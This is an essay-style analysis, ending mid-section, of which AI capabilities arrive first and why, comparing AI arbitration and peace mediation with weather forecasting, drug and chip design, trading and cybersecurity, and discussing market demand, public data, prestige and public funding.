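The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, is now trying AI on disputes that need more judgement. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). These claims are usually small and rest on fairly standard contracts. The association had about 1,400 past decisions to train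 on, according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025). That is nearly four times the number of peace agreements CSIS collected for its Ukraine simulator, and construction cases are far more alike than peace agreements are.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* summarises each side's claims and evidence, and both sides can correct the summary. It then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator edits and signs. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, but doesn't give a price. In 2024, a human arbitrator's flat fee for a fast-track construction case was $1,750, on top of filing fees (American Arbitration Association). A 35 to 45 percent saving on that fee alone would be about $610 to $790.

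The association says its savings figures come from "early results", but it had already given nearly the same figures in 2025. A paying market got the AI arbitrator built, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not produced a single decision as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Lawyers were interested but reluctant to go first, according to Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026).

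Requiring both sides to agree shrinks the market considerably. If 30 percent of companies would accept an AI arbitrator and each side decided independently, both would accept one in only 9 percent of disputes. The association has since introduced a Resolution Simulator, which predicts for one party how an arbitrator might see its case. It can be sold to one side without the other's agreement, as can the software that bargains for Walmart.

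### Why wars attract less investment

Online marketplaces handle millions of similar disputes, so software costs them very little per dispute. By contrast, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, each with its own history. Buyers and sellers also usually want their dispute resolved, and the marketplace wants both to come back.

A mediator can't find a compromise that both sides prefer if one side would rather continue the dispute. In a war, one side may expect to win, or may use the talks to rearm. A leader may fear losing power once the fighting stops. In a constitutional dispute, a region may want to discuss independence while the government refuses to.

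Civilians would gain most from peace, but they seldom take part in the talks and can't pay the mediator. Governments such as Norway and Qatar pay for mediation, partly for the influence it brings, but most of that money is spent on people and meetings. In the investment rule, unwilling parties lower p, and the absence of beneficiaries from the talks lowers a.

The cost, C, is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Konya and colleagues used a commercial language model and an existing platform, and a peace organisation could now do the same with much better models. A shortage of software is probably no longer the main obstacle to AI in peace mediation.

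### Trust and neutrality

Both sides also have to believe that a mediator is neutral. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked Americans about a proposal for nuclear disarmament. When told it came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally, but only 44 percent did when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A fair draft from an American AI model could meet the same reaction in Moscow or Beijing, as could one from a Chinese model in Washington.

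Governments would have good reasons to distrust an AI mediator. A mediator is most useful when it knows what each side would secretly accept, but few governments would enter that into a system run by a foreign company. Whoever controls the model could also bias its drafts. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that biased statements had caused the shifts in opinion in their citizens' assembly, but they were testing their own system on people who were not trying to manipulate it.

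Some people object to AI mediation regardless of its quality. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more. Experience may build trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely to use it.

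Courts may also limit the use of AI in arbitration. A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Losing parties could cite such a ruling to challenge other awards, which would make AI less attractive to companies that want a final decision.

Careful design can help. In the Israeli and Palestinian project, native speakers compared versions of the language model's output without knowing how each had been made, and the organisers used the version the speakers preferred. Representatives of both sides approved the questions and checked the results. The final vote involved no AI, so nobody had to trust the model to know whether people supported a statement. These steps needed people whom each side already trusted, and organisers can't quickly find such people by spending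 more money.

A good record in low-stakes cases would also help, which is one advantage of starting with small construction claims. Peace mediators could likewise start with local disputes over water or grazing, or with the timetable for an aid convoy. A mistake there could still lead to deaths, but the parties could check the result within days and stop using the tool if it favoured one side.

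## Weather forecasting, a public good with superhuman AI

Since 2022, Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind have all built AI that forecasts the weather of the whole planet, and the best AI systems now beat the best conventional ones on most measures. If paying customers decided which AI systems exist, we would expect weather forecasting to have been neglected, because forecasts are a public good that anyone can look up for free.

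Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve physics equations to predict how air, heat and moisture will move. The leading system of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that began work in 1975 and is now supported by 35 states.

### How a learned forecaster works

An AI forecaster learns from past weather instead of solving the equations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe DeepMind's first global system, which makes a forecast like this:

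1. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago. Each covers about a million grid points, no more than 28 kilometres apart, with 227 values at every point for things like wind, temperature and humidity at different heights.
2. A neural network passes information between near and distant points and predicts how each value will change over the next six hours.
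3. GraphCast adds these changes to the current snapshot to produce the next one.
4. It then treats its own prediction as the present and repeats the process. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

DeepMind trained the network on 39 years of weather data to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the actual weather. Small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, so the researchers gradually lengthened the training forecasts from one step to 12.

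Training a model to minimize squared error makes its forecasts blurry when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the prediction with the smallest expected error is a weak storm in both places. This is why GraphCast's longer forecasts are blurry. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by starting each step from random noise and refining it into one sharp, plausible outcome. Running GenCast 50 times gives 50 possible futures, which forecasters call an ensemble. If the storm hits the city in ten of them, the estimated chance is 20 percent.

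Forecasters usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, and x and x′ are any two forecasts in the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble has two forecasts, 18°C and 22°C, and the actual temperature is 20°C. The average miss is 2 degrees. The average difference between forecasts is also 2 degrees, including the zero difference between each forecast and itself. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, or 2 − 1 = 1. A forecaster who had confidently predicted 22°C would score 2, which is worse.

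DeepMind tested both systems on years left out of their training. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. It took less than a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's forecast took about an hour on a supercomputer. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations and took about eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast.

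### The best systems in 2026

ECMWF soon built its own AI forecaster, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), a single-forecast version went into daily operation in February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble followed in July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based system's for most variables. For rain, the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based system.

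A second version went live in May 2026 and added forecasts of waves and snow cover, both better than those of the physics-based system (ECMWF (2026)). In December ECMWF introduced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026)).

Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, is more accurate still. It produces a new forecast every hour, using live satellite images as well as ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the new AIFS ensemble over six weeks in July and August. For conditions above the surface, WeatherNext 3 scored about 10 percent better in the first week of the forecast. It gives about six hours more warning than Google's previous model, which was a little over a year old. Physics-based forecasting used to gain about a day of warning per decade, so this is roughly twice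 the old pace.

Google's own researchers ran these tests, but the company also cites live evaluations that rank WeatherNext 3 first. These come from Brightband, another weather AI company, which scores models against real observations as they come in (Gear Live (2026)). Evidence is still lacking for the most dangerous rain. Rasp and colleagues scored rainfall only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare to give reliable scores.

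No meteorologist could forecast the whole planet's weather ten days ahead without a computer, so the fair comparison, as with protein structures, is with the best software that experts had built. AI forecasting systems are superhuman by that standard. The tests don't show that AI is better than human forecasters at deciding when to warn a town about a flood.

AI weather models take little computing power to train and run. According to ECMWF's annual report for 2025, AIFS uses up to 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based system, although it still relies on that system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Training WeatherNext 3 took about 14 chip-years. The trading firm XTX has enough GPUs to supply that many chip-years in about five hours, though its chips are different. Based on the figures in Rasp and colleagues' paper, about 27 chips running continuously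 could produce a new 64-member forecast every hour.

### What the public had already paid for

GraphCast learned from ERA5, an archive that ECMWF produces for the European Union's climate service. To make it, ECMWF fed old measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft through a single version of its physics-based model, which filled the gaps between the measurements. ERA5 is an hourly record of the whole atmosphere back to 1940, and anyone can use it for free. Rasp and colleagues call it "a major contributor to the rapid advancement of AI weather models". DeepMind's protein work similarly depended on a public archive of protein structures. ECMWF is now producing a successor, ERA6, and expects to publish the first part in late 2027 (ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026)).

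ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* gives the organisation's revenue as £189.2 million (about $240 million), of which its member and co-operating states contributed £62.7 million directly. Most of the rest came from outside funding, including EU programmes, and from sales of forecasts and data. These figures exclude most of the cost of the satellites, which is in the billions.

With the archive in place, building an AI forecaster was cheap. Training GraphCast took four weeks on 32 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $65,000, not counting salaries and failed experiments. ECMWF set aside £8.365 million for a four-year machine-learning project, which works out to about 1 percent of its revenue each year.

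AI forecasters also need new observations every day. ECMWF collects 800 million daily and uses about 60 million in its physics-based system. In November, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described a real-time test of AI that predicts the weather directly from observations. Such AI could eventually make the physics-based model less important, but the observations would matter just as much. Some of them come from American agencies, and European officials warned in January that planned US science cuts could leave blind spots in climate research (AFP's *US cuts in funding risk climate research 'blind' spots* (2026)).

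### Scores, daily results and prestige

Researchers also had an agreed way to compare forecasts. Weather centres had published standard scores for decades, and in 2020 researchers released WeatherBench, a public test for AI forecasters. Google worked with ECMWF to choose the main scores for WeatherBench's 2023 successor (Google Research (2023)). Eos' *Machine learning masters weather prediction* argues that a clearly defined problem and easily accessible data help newcomers take part. In 2022, Ryan Keisler published a single-author paper on a model that rivalled some operational physics-based systems on several measures.

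Forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, so ECMWF could run AIFS beside its physics-based system and see which did better. This probably helps explain why AIFS was adopted quickly. It went into operation just over two years after the GraphCast paper, whereas NET-VISA, which looks for nuclear tests in sensor data, took about 13 years to be fully approved.

Scientific prestige seems to have been a strong motive for DeepMind. It published GraphCast in *Science* and GenCast in *Nature*, and gave away GraphCast's code and trained model. Commercial products came later. When Google launched WeatherNext 2, it said it was "taking our research out of the lab" (Google's *WeatherNext 2*). In August 2026, when it was already selling products, it still released a free cyclone model that can give an extra day of warning (Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting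 cyclones* (2026)).

Prestige also has commercial value, since it helps a company recruit researchers and impress customers. But laboratories seeking prestige are drawn to different problems from those customers would choose. Weather forecasting suited these laboratories because it offered a famous problem, a respected opponent and a score that nobody could dispute.

### Was there a market after all?

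A defender of the demand theory could reply that weather forecasting has always had customers. Electricity companies need forecasts of wind and sunshine, insurers need to prepare for storm claims, and traders bet on the price of gas before a cold spell. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on wind power, and WeatherNext 3 forecasts wind at roughly the height of a turbine. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) promotes these wind forecasts to renewable energy developers and grid operators. Start-ups such as WindBorne Systems, which flies its own weather balloons, have also built AI forecasters.

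Demand from these customers helps explain the products of 2025 and 2026, but not the ERA5 archive. Energy companies and insurers had wanted better forecasts for decades without building anything like it. WindBorne uses ERA5 as ground truth when it scores its own model. In October 2025 ECMWF made all its real-time data free, including data it had previously sold. A company that depended on those sales would have been unlikely to do this.

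Governments are the more important buyers. The Finnish state, for example, covered 51 percent of its weather institute's expenses in 2024, while sales of public and commercial services brought in €18.3 million, about a fifth of the total (Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Finances*). This government demand isn't commercial. Governments pay because storm warnings save lives and property, even though the warnings bring in no revenue from most of the people they protect.

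I think the reply defends only a weak version of the theory, in which somebody with money has to want the system. The stronger version, in which private customers decide what gets built, doesn't hold for weather forecasting. Public spending cut the cost (C in the investment rule) and raised the chance of success (p), so a company could go ahead even though it captured a tiny share of the value.

Weather forecasting is also an easier public good to fund than peace. A country benefits from a good forecast of its own weather even if its neighbours don't help pay for it, whereas a peace agreement works only if the other side keeps it too. ECMWF also allows 35 states to share the cost of forecasting.

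### What diplomacy and mediation lack

| | Weather forecasting | Diplomacy and mediation | Could anyone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 57,000 six-hourly snapshots in GraphCast's training period | 374 agreements in CSIS's collection for its Ukraine simulator | Partly, from old government records |
| Score | Error against the weather that occurred | No agreed measure of a good settlement | Yes for narrow tasks, probably not for whole negotiations |
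| Institutional buyer | National weather services and ECMWF | Ministries and the UN, mostly buying office tools and small projects | Yes, if enough states agreed |

Governments could release more records of finished negotiations, but even a complete diplomatic archive would be much less useful for training a model than ERA5. The physics of the atmosphere hasn't changed since 1980, so data on old storms still helps a model predict new ones, whereas governments and their aims change. ECMWF can also use physics to fill the gaps between weather stations, while nobody has equations for what a negotiator would secretly have accepted. Simulated negotiations could supply plenty of examples, but only of how the simulated parties behave.

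Some scores would be easy to set up. A public contest could ask AI systems and diplomats for the chance that a ceasefire will last another 30 days, and score each answer by its squared error, so that lower scores are better. Someone who said 70 percent would score 0.09 if the ceasefire held and 0.49 if it collapsed. The contest would produce far fewer results than weather forecasting does, but they would arrive within weeks.

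Advice is harder to score than predictions. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so a meteorologist can compare ten forecasts of the same storm with what happened, but nobody can rerun peace talks to see how a different draft agreement would have done. A system could therefore become superhuman at predicting which ceasefires will fail without becoming good at preventing those failures.

An institutional buyer may be the easiest of the three to create. Rival states already jointly fund the CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests and has a budget more than half the size of ECMWF's revenue, so money alone is not the obstacle. A shared centre for mediation could maintain records of ceasefires, run the contests and buy tools that every member can use. States would probably keep their bargaining strategies to themselves, so the centre would do better to start with translation, monitoring and comparing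 drafts.

Good public scores might also attract laboratories that have no diplomatic customers. A respected contest on real diplomatic tasks could give them a chance to win prestige, as the board game Diplomacy gave Meta.

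## Do dangerous capabilities arrive before cooperative ones?

If private customers alone decided which AI systems get built, only the first four of the eight domains below would have superhuman systems. The sums mix investment, revenue and public budgets, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Domain | Main payer | Money | Speed of feedback | Evidence of superhuman performance | Hazard | Use for cooperation |
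|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design | Investors; governments for the data | Billions of dollars | Weeks for protein shapes, years for medicines | Strong for protein shapes, none for medicines | Toxins, perhaps viruses | Little |
| Chip design | Chip companies and investors | Hundreds of millions for start-ups | Minutes to days, then months at the factory | Disputed | Faster AI development | Little |
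| Trading | Trading firms themselves | Billions | Minutes | Clear for speed and scale, unknown for forecasts | Crashes and collusion | Almost none |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Probably billions, unpublished | Seconds to days | Clear for scale; general models out-persuade experts by text | Mass manipulation and fraud | Little |
| Negotiation and diplomacy | Companies; ministries and universities | About $100 million for Pactum, unpublished for diplomacy | Weeks for contracts, years for peace | Only for scale | Bluffing and one-sided advantage | Direct |
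| Treaty verification | Governments | Hundreds of millions a year, mostly not for AI | Daily for earthquakes, almost never for violations | Good for small seismic events | Spying | Direct |
| Mediation | Technology companies and donors | Probably millions, no published total | Minutes for approval, years for peace | None against professionals | Biased drafts | Direct |
| Weather | Governments; technology companies | Hundreds of millions a year, little of it for AI | Hours to days | Strong | Very little | Indirect |

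Mediation and diplomacy attract much less money than drug design or trading, but superhuman performance did not always reach the commercial domains first. NET-VISA, a cooperative system, was running by 2012, eight years before AlphaFold 2 won its contest. It could already detect small seismic events that expert analysts had missed, though its full adoption came late.

### Explanations other than demand

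Private demand best explains which systems companies keep improving and keep secret. Trading models, Meta's ad models, Isomorphic's drug-design engine and Pactum's bargaining software all have owners who expect to make money from them. Private demand explains much less about where superhuman performance first appeared, since AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and NET-VISA had no private customer when their developers built them.

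The supply of data fits those three cases better. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast learned from public archives that took decades to build, and NET-VISA learned from the monitoring network's own records. Diplomacy has no comparable data. However, the supply of data depends partly on demand. Meta has records of clicks because advertisers pay for the service that produces them. Chip design has also attracted plenty of investment even though companies keep most of their designs private.

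IFP expects AI to succeed first where people can also check solutions quickly and put new capabilities to use quickly. It contrasts mathematics and programming with particle physics, where researchers have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Comparisons within a single domain help to test this, because the customers stay the same:

- Drug companies would pay far more for a finished medicine than for a protein's shape, but AI mastered shapes first, and a contest can score those within months.
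- Chip companies want good timing as well as short wires. Cadence's program beat human experts on wire length, which is the easier of the two to estimate early, but mostly lost to them on timing.
- Governments pay for both seismic monitoring and nuclear inspections. Only seismic monitoring has a daily supply of confirmed events to test against, and only there has anyone shown AI outperforming the experts.

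In each pair the second task may simply be harder, so these comparisons aren't conclusive.

Prestige helps explain projects that had neither customers nor a government order. Google and DeepMind built the best-known system in four of the eight domains: AlphaFold 2, AlphaChip, GraphCast and the Habermas Machine. (AlphaChip also improved Google's own chips.) Prestige can't explain trading, where firms hide their best work. Companies seeking prestige also seem more willing to fund a first demonstration, such as Cicero or the Habermas Machine, than years of use. They need profits from somewhere else, and Google's and Meta's came largely from advertising.

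State demand explains weather forecasting, treaty verification and the protein archive. But states mostly buy what helps their own citizens or armed forces, which may be why test monitoring has had a large budget and mediation has not.

I think ease of checking best predicts which tasks AI masters first, and demand best predicts what happens afterwards. Eight cases can't prove this. Even if each of the five causes were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. These cover fewer, because customers, data and quick feedback occur together in advertising and are mostly missing together in peace mediation. The cases also aren't a random sample. Four have rich customers, three concern cooperation, and weather forecasting looked like an exception from the start.

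A better test would follow one domain while one cause changed, as Acemoglu and Linn did with drug markets. The nuclear test ban treaty comes closest, because it created an organisation that later helped pay for NET-VISA, but statistical methods and computers also improved in the meantime.

### A simple model of arrival

The order in which two systems arrive depends on when each becomes technically possible and on how long people then take to build and adopt it:

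arrival = feasibility date + investment delay

In a hypothetical example, a hazardous system and a cooperative one become feasible at the same time. The hazardous system has eager customers and arrives 3 months later, while the cooperative one takes 18 months. These numbers are my own illustration, not estimates.

| Scenario | Hazardous system arrives | Cooperative system arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
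| Both feasible at month 0 | Month 3 | Month 18 | 15 months |
| Donors cut the cooperative system's delay by 12 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Cooperative system feasible only at month 12, with no delay at all | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |

In the last scenario, money for building the cooperative system can't reduce the gap below 9 months, even if it eliminates the delay after the system becomes feasible. Reducing the gap further would require the cooperative system to become feasible earlier or the hazardous one to arrive later. Funding could make the cooperative system feasible earlier if the obstacle were missing data, but probably not if the system needed more capable general models.

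Delaying the hazardous system is usually harder than speeding up the cooperative one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that if one developer gives up a profitable project, another may take it over, whereas anyone can speed up a useful tool without everyone's agreement.

A 15-month gap could matter a great deal at the present pace. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. A defensive tool designed for the models of 15 months earlier might have been useless against it.

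The gain from funding also depends on what would have happened without it. If companies would have delivered the cooperative tool by month 10 anyway, donors who deliver it at month 6 gain only 4 months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that even a temporary lead can be worth the money if it comes at a crucial time. Four months could matter if governments were negotiating an AI agreement at the time, but might not matter a year later.

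Whether a tool arrives before a danger also matters only if the tool addresses that danger. Forethought compares risk-reducing capabilities with the risks "they correspond to". Better screening of DNA orders might help stop an AI-designed virus if it arrived first, but a mediation tool would not.

### Do markets favour danger?

Chip design at least partly supports the claim that markets deliver dangerous capabilities first. Customers pay for faster chip design, which may also speed up AI development. A cooperative tool would let rival states check what each other's AI chips are computing, but the parts specific to treaties depend mostly on charities and public research agencies.

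Drug design supports the claim less clearly, because universities and non-profits built some of the most worrying biological tools. General models also make specialist tools easier to use. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 general models could operate biological design programs such as AlphaFold 3 on tasks with both helpful and harmful uses. Seven refused every task. Cai and colleagues concluded that current models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design but plan inconsistently. The danger here comes from combining tools that different people paid for, often for unrelated reasons.

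Trading hardly supports the claim at all. Despite its huge computing budgets, its main direct danger is a financial crash.

Cybersecurity is a useful ninth case because the same skill serves attack and defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so the programming improvements that companies were paying for also made it better at hacking.

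But defenders also pay for these capabilities. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase were among the first partners to receive the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge after that. It estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, so buyers have a strong reason to pay. A bank that fixes its own software keeps much of the benefit, so the capturable share is far higher than for a treaty.

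The market works less well for widely used free software that nobody owns. Anthropic donated $4 million to organisations that support such software, 4% of the value of the credits. Organisations can also buy protection without using it. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about attackers who use AI agents with cheap open models. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, but the attacks had become faster and more persistent.

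Anthropic tried to influence the order of arrival by giving defenders access first. In the model above, this lengthens the attackers' delay but not the defenders'. The advantage lasts only until another developer releases a similar system, so defenders have to fix their software before then.

These cases suggest that markets favour capabilities that a single buyer can use alone, whether they are dangerous or protective. A company can buy a faster chip-design process or a more secure network without anyone else's consent, but an arms treaty requires other parties to agree. A dangerous capability arrives before its remedy when it is a by-product of something a company wants for itself and the remedy needs many parties to act together.

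### The general-model objection

The strongest objection to this argument is that cooperative AI may get built without customers asking for it. If general models improve at many tasks together, demand for better programming could also make them better at mediation, even if no mediator pays for AI.

Test scores rise together. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

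Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an even closer relationship in scores from July 2026. The study covered 96 model versions on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. A single underlying dimension captured 79 percent of the variation in scores. When Zhu predicted each of the four work-related scores from a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks, the predictions accounted for about 77 percent of the differences between models.

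Different abilities could also improve together without a common cause. About half of the variation in Zhu's main factor follows release date, so newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want many of them and developers pay to improve each one, so demand would still determine which abilities improve.

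Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the main dimension, a weaker one separated models good at using computers from models good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, which fitted the company's focus on programming agents. The pattern had only borderline statistical significance. Models still had different strengths in 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 15 points on one programming test, while Sol led on a test of command-line work.

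The correlations make it likely that a better general model will also be a better adviser to a diplomat, but none of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests diplomacy or mediation.

### General models against specialised ones

Direct comparisons of general and specialised models have mixed results. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, asked 28 models what conclusions a set of laboratory images and measurements could support. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 percent. The best general model scored 54.9 percent and the best specialised one 29.0 percent. But the four specialised models all came from one family, so their lower scores may be due more to that family than to specialisation.

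Specialised training worked much better in *FrontierMat* (2026), for which Chen, Huang and colleagues wrote 330 questions based on current materials research. Their extra training raised a small open model's score from 36.7 to 55.4 percent, about level with the best general model, GPT-6 Astra, at 53.7 percent. The small model's results on general tests did not decline overall. However, they used their own benchmark to guide the training, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

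Protein folding is the clearest exception to the objection. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading general models to write out the positions of a protein's atoms without tools. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the model and the set of proteins. Randomly generated chains scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialised program from Meta, scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins.

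Liu and colleagues then connected a specialised folding program to a language model. The combination worked well on short proteins, but it was no more accurate than a comparable system without the language model. Training the language model on proteins also lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 77.4 to 70.3 percent.

A general model doesn't have to predict how proteins fold itself, because it can run a specialised program and read the output. Such programs can also use much less computing. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) notes that two specialised protein-design models used negligible computing compared with agents built on language models. Better general models may therefore increase the use of narrow systems instead of replacing them.

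These results suggest that the objection is weakest for data least like language, such as protein coordinates, price movements or ground vibrations, and strongest for reading, arguing and drafting. Those tasks make up much of diplomacy and mediation, so I think the objection largely succeeds there. The lack of a market for a specialised AI mediator matters less if an ordinary AI subscription can supply most of the skill. The objection is weaker for treaty verification, which often depends on sensor data and special equipment.

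### What general models still need

A better general model doesn't come with governments' private records of past negotiations. A ministry also needs a secure way to run the model before officials can safely enter the ministry's current bargaining limits.

Tests are missing too, and general models have a weakness that matters for cooperation. On FrontierMat questions with several correct options, 83 percent of the models' wrong answers included a result that the study had not reported. Chen and colleagues found that the models failed mainly by choosing what was plausible over what researchers had observed. A treaty inspector who made that mistake could accuse a government of a violation that never happened.

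Tools don't necessarily solve this. When Han and colleagues let 11 models search the web, and let most of them run code too, the best score rose only from 54.9 to 56.1 percent. More information doesn't help much if a model can't identify what its evidence supports. An institution would have to test models for this ability on realistic treaty evidence, including cases where the right answer is that the evidence is inconclusive.

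Trust and adoption take time even when the technology works, as NET-VISA's slow approval showed. Suppose, in the arrival model, that building the software accounts for 8 of the cooperative system's 18 months of delay, and that testing, access to records and approval account for the other 10. If a general AI model removed all the building work, the cooperative system would arrive in month 10, still 7 months after the hazardous one.

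Part of that remaining delay is useful. An untested verification system could start a crisis, and a mediator that leaked secrets could end the talks. Institutions can safely shorten the delay by doing some of the testing before they need the tool, but they can't skip testing.

### When cooperation itself is the danger

Coordination tools can also help people cooperate in ways that harm everyone else. A cartel, in which companies secretly agree to keep prices high, has much the same problems as an arms treaty. Its members have to agree on terms, detect cheating and punish it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that detecting secret price cuts is one of a cartel's main difficulties. A confidential system that let rival states check each other's weapons could also let rival companies check each other's prices.

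Cartels have already hired neutral verifiers. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped makers of chemicals called organic peroxides run a cartel in the 1990s. It kept their agreement in its safe, collected their sales figures and calculated how far each had strayed from its agreed share. The European Commission penalised it in 2003. AI could provide a similar service more cheaply and with fewer human witnesses.

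In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords were sharing confidential data through the software and competing less as a result. RealPage denied this, and in 2025 it agreed to a settlement that limited the data its software could use. Programs may also be able to collude without an agreement. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, automated traders learned to collude without communicating.

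Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so the outcome depends on what each believes the others will do. Plotters take a risk when they ask colleagues for support, because any colleague might report them. A trusted, confidential AI intermediary could reduce that risk, but it could equally help officers and legislators who want to resist a coup find each other.

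Tools for making commitments can be harmful too. A government that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. Forethought fears a race in which each side tries to commit first so that it can extort the others. A binding agreement could also lock in a bad decision before people understand it well enough to change it.

The labels "hazardous" and "cooperative" therefore describe uses better than they describe systems. Even a single agreement can be both. If two AI companies agree to delay a powerful model until they have tested it, they may make everyone safer, but they are also competitors agreeing to withhold a product. Customers can't easily tell whether the companies cared more about safety or about limiting competition.

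One way to tell these uses apart is by what outsiders can see of the agreement. The parties to an arms treaty can publish its terms and their names while keeping the inspection evidence private, but a price-fixing cartel or a group plotting a coup usually has to hide its existence. A verification service that publicly registered every agreement it monitored would suit most treaties and be nearly useless to a cartel. It would also be useless for some peace talks, because enemies often need to meet in secret before they can admit to their own supporters that they are talking.

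## What public funding could change

Governments already spend a lot on AI, but far more goes to their armed forces than to tools for cooperation. The sums below come from different years and cover different things.

| Public money | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 2026 budget year | Mostly drones and other vehicles, with some software |
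| US military request for AI | $1.8 billion | 2025 budget year | AI projects across the armed forces |
| Britain's "digital targeting web" | Over £1 billion | To 2027 | Software and networks that link sensors to weapons |
| IAEA nuclear verification | €171.4 million | 2026 | Mostly inspections and equipment, little AI |
| CTBTO | $139 million | 2025 | The whole organisation, little AI |
| Scaling Trust, a British research programme | £49.8 million | Several years | Research on AI agents that make agreements |

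The American figures are requests to Congress, so actual spending may differ. The $1.8 billion the US military requested for AI in one year is about five times what the CTBTO and the IAEA together spend on verifying nuclear agreements worldwide. Foreign ministries don't seem to publish what they spend on AI for negotiation, so diplomacy is not in the table.

Military money can help cooperation. The US Defense Department paid for seismographs that later helped monitor nuclear tests, and its research agency ran one of the contests described below. But public funding doesn't favour cooperation by default, because each government mainly buys what helps its own country.

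Military projects also tend to have a customer from the start. In December 2026 Britain announced the first two contracts under a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early buyer from AI start-ups. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models. Doubleword will receive £2 million to make AI cheaper for the government to run. Sovereign AI, the state programme whose fund also has a stake in Isomorphic Labs, runs the scheme. The same kind of contract could pay for tools for treaty inspectors, but a department would have to ask for them.

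### Britain's Scaling Trust programme

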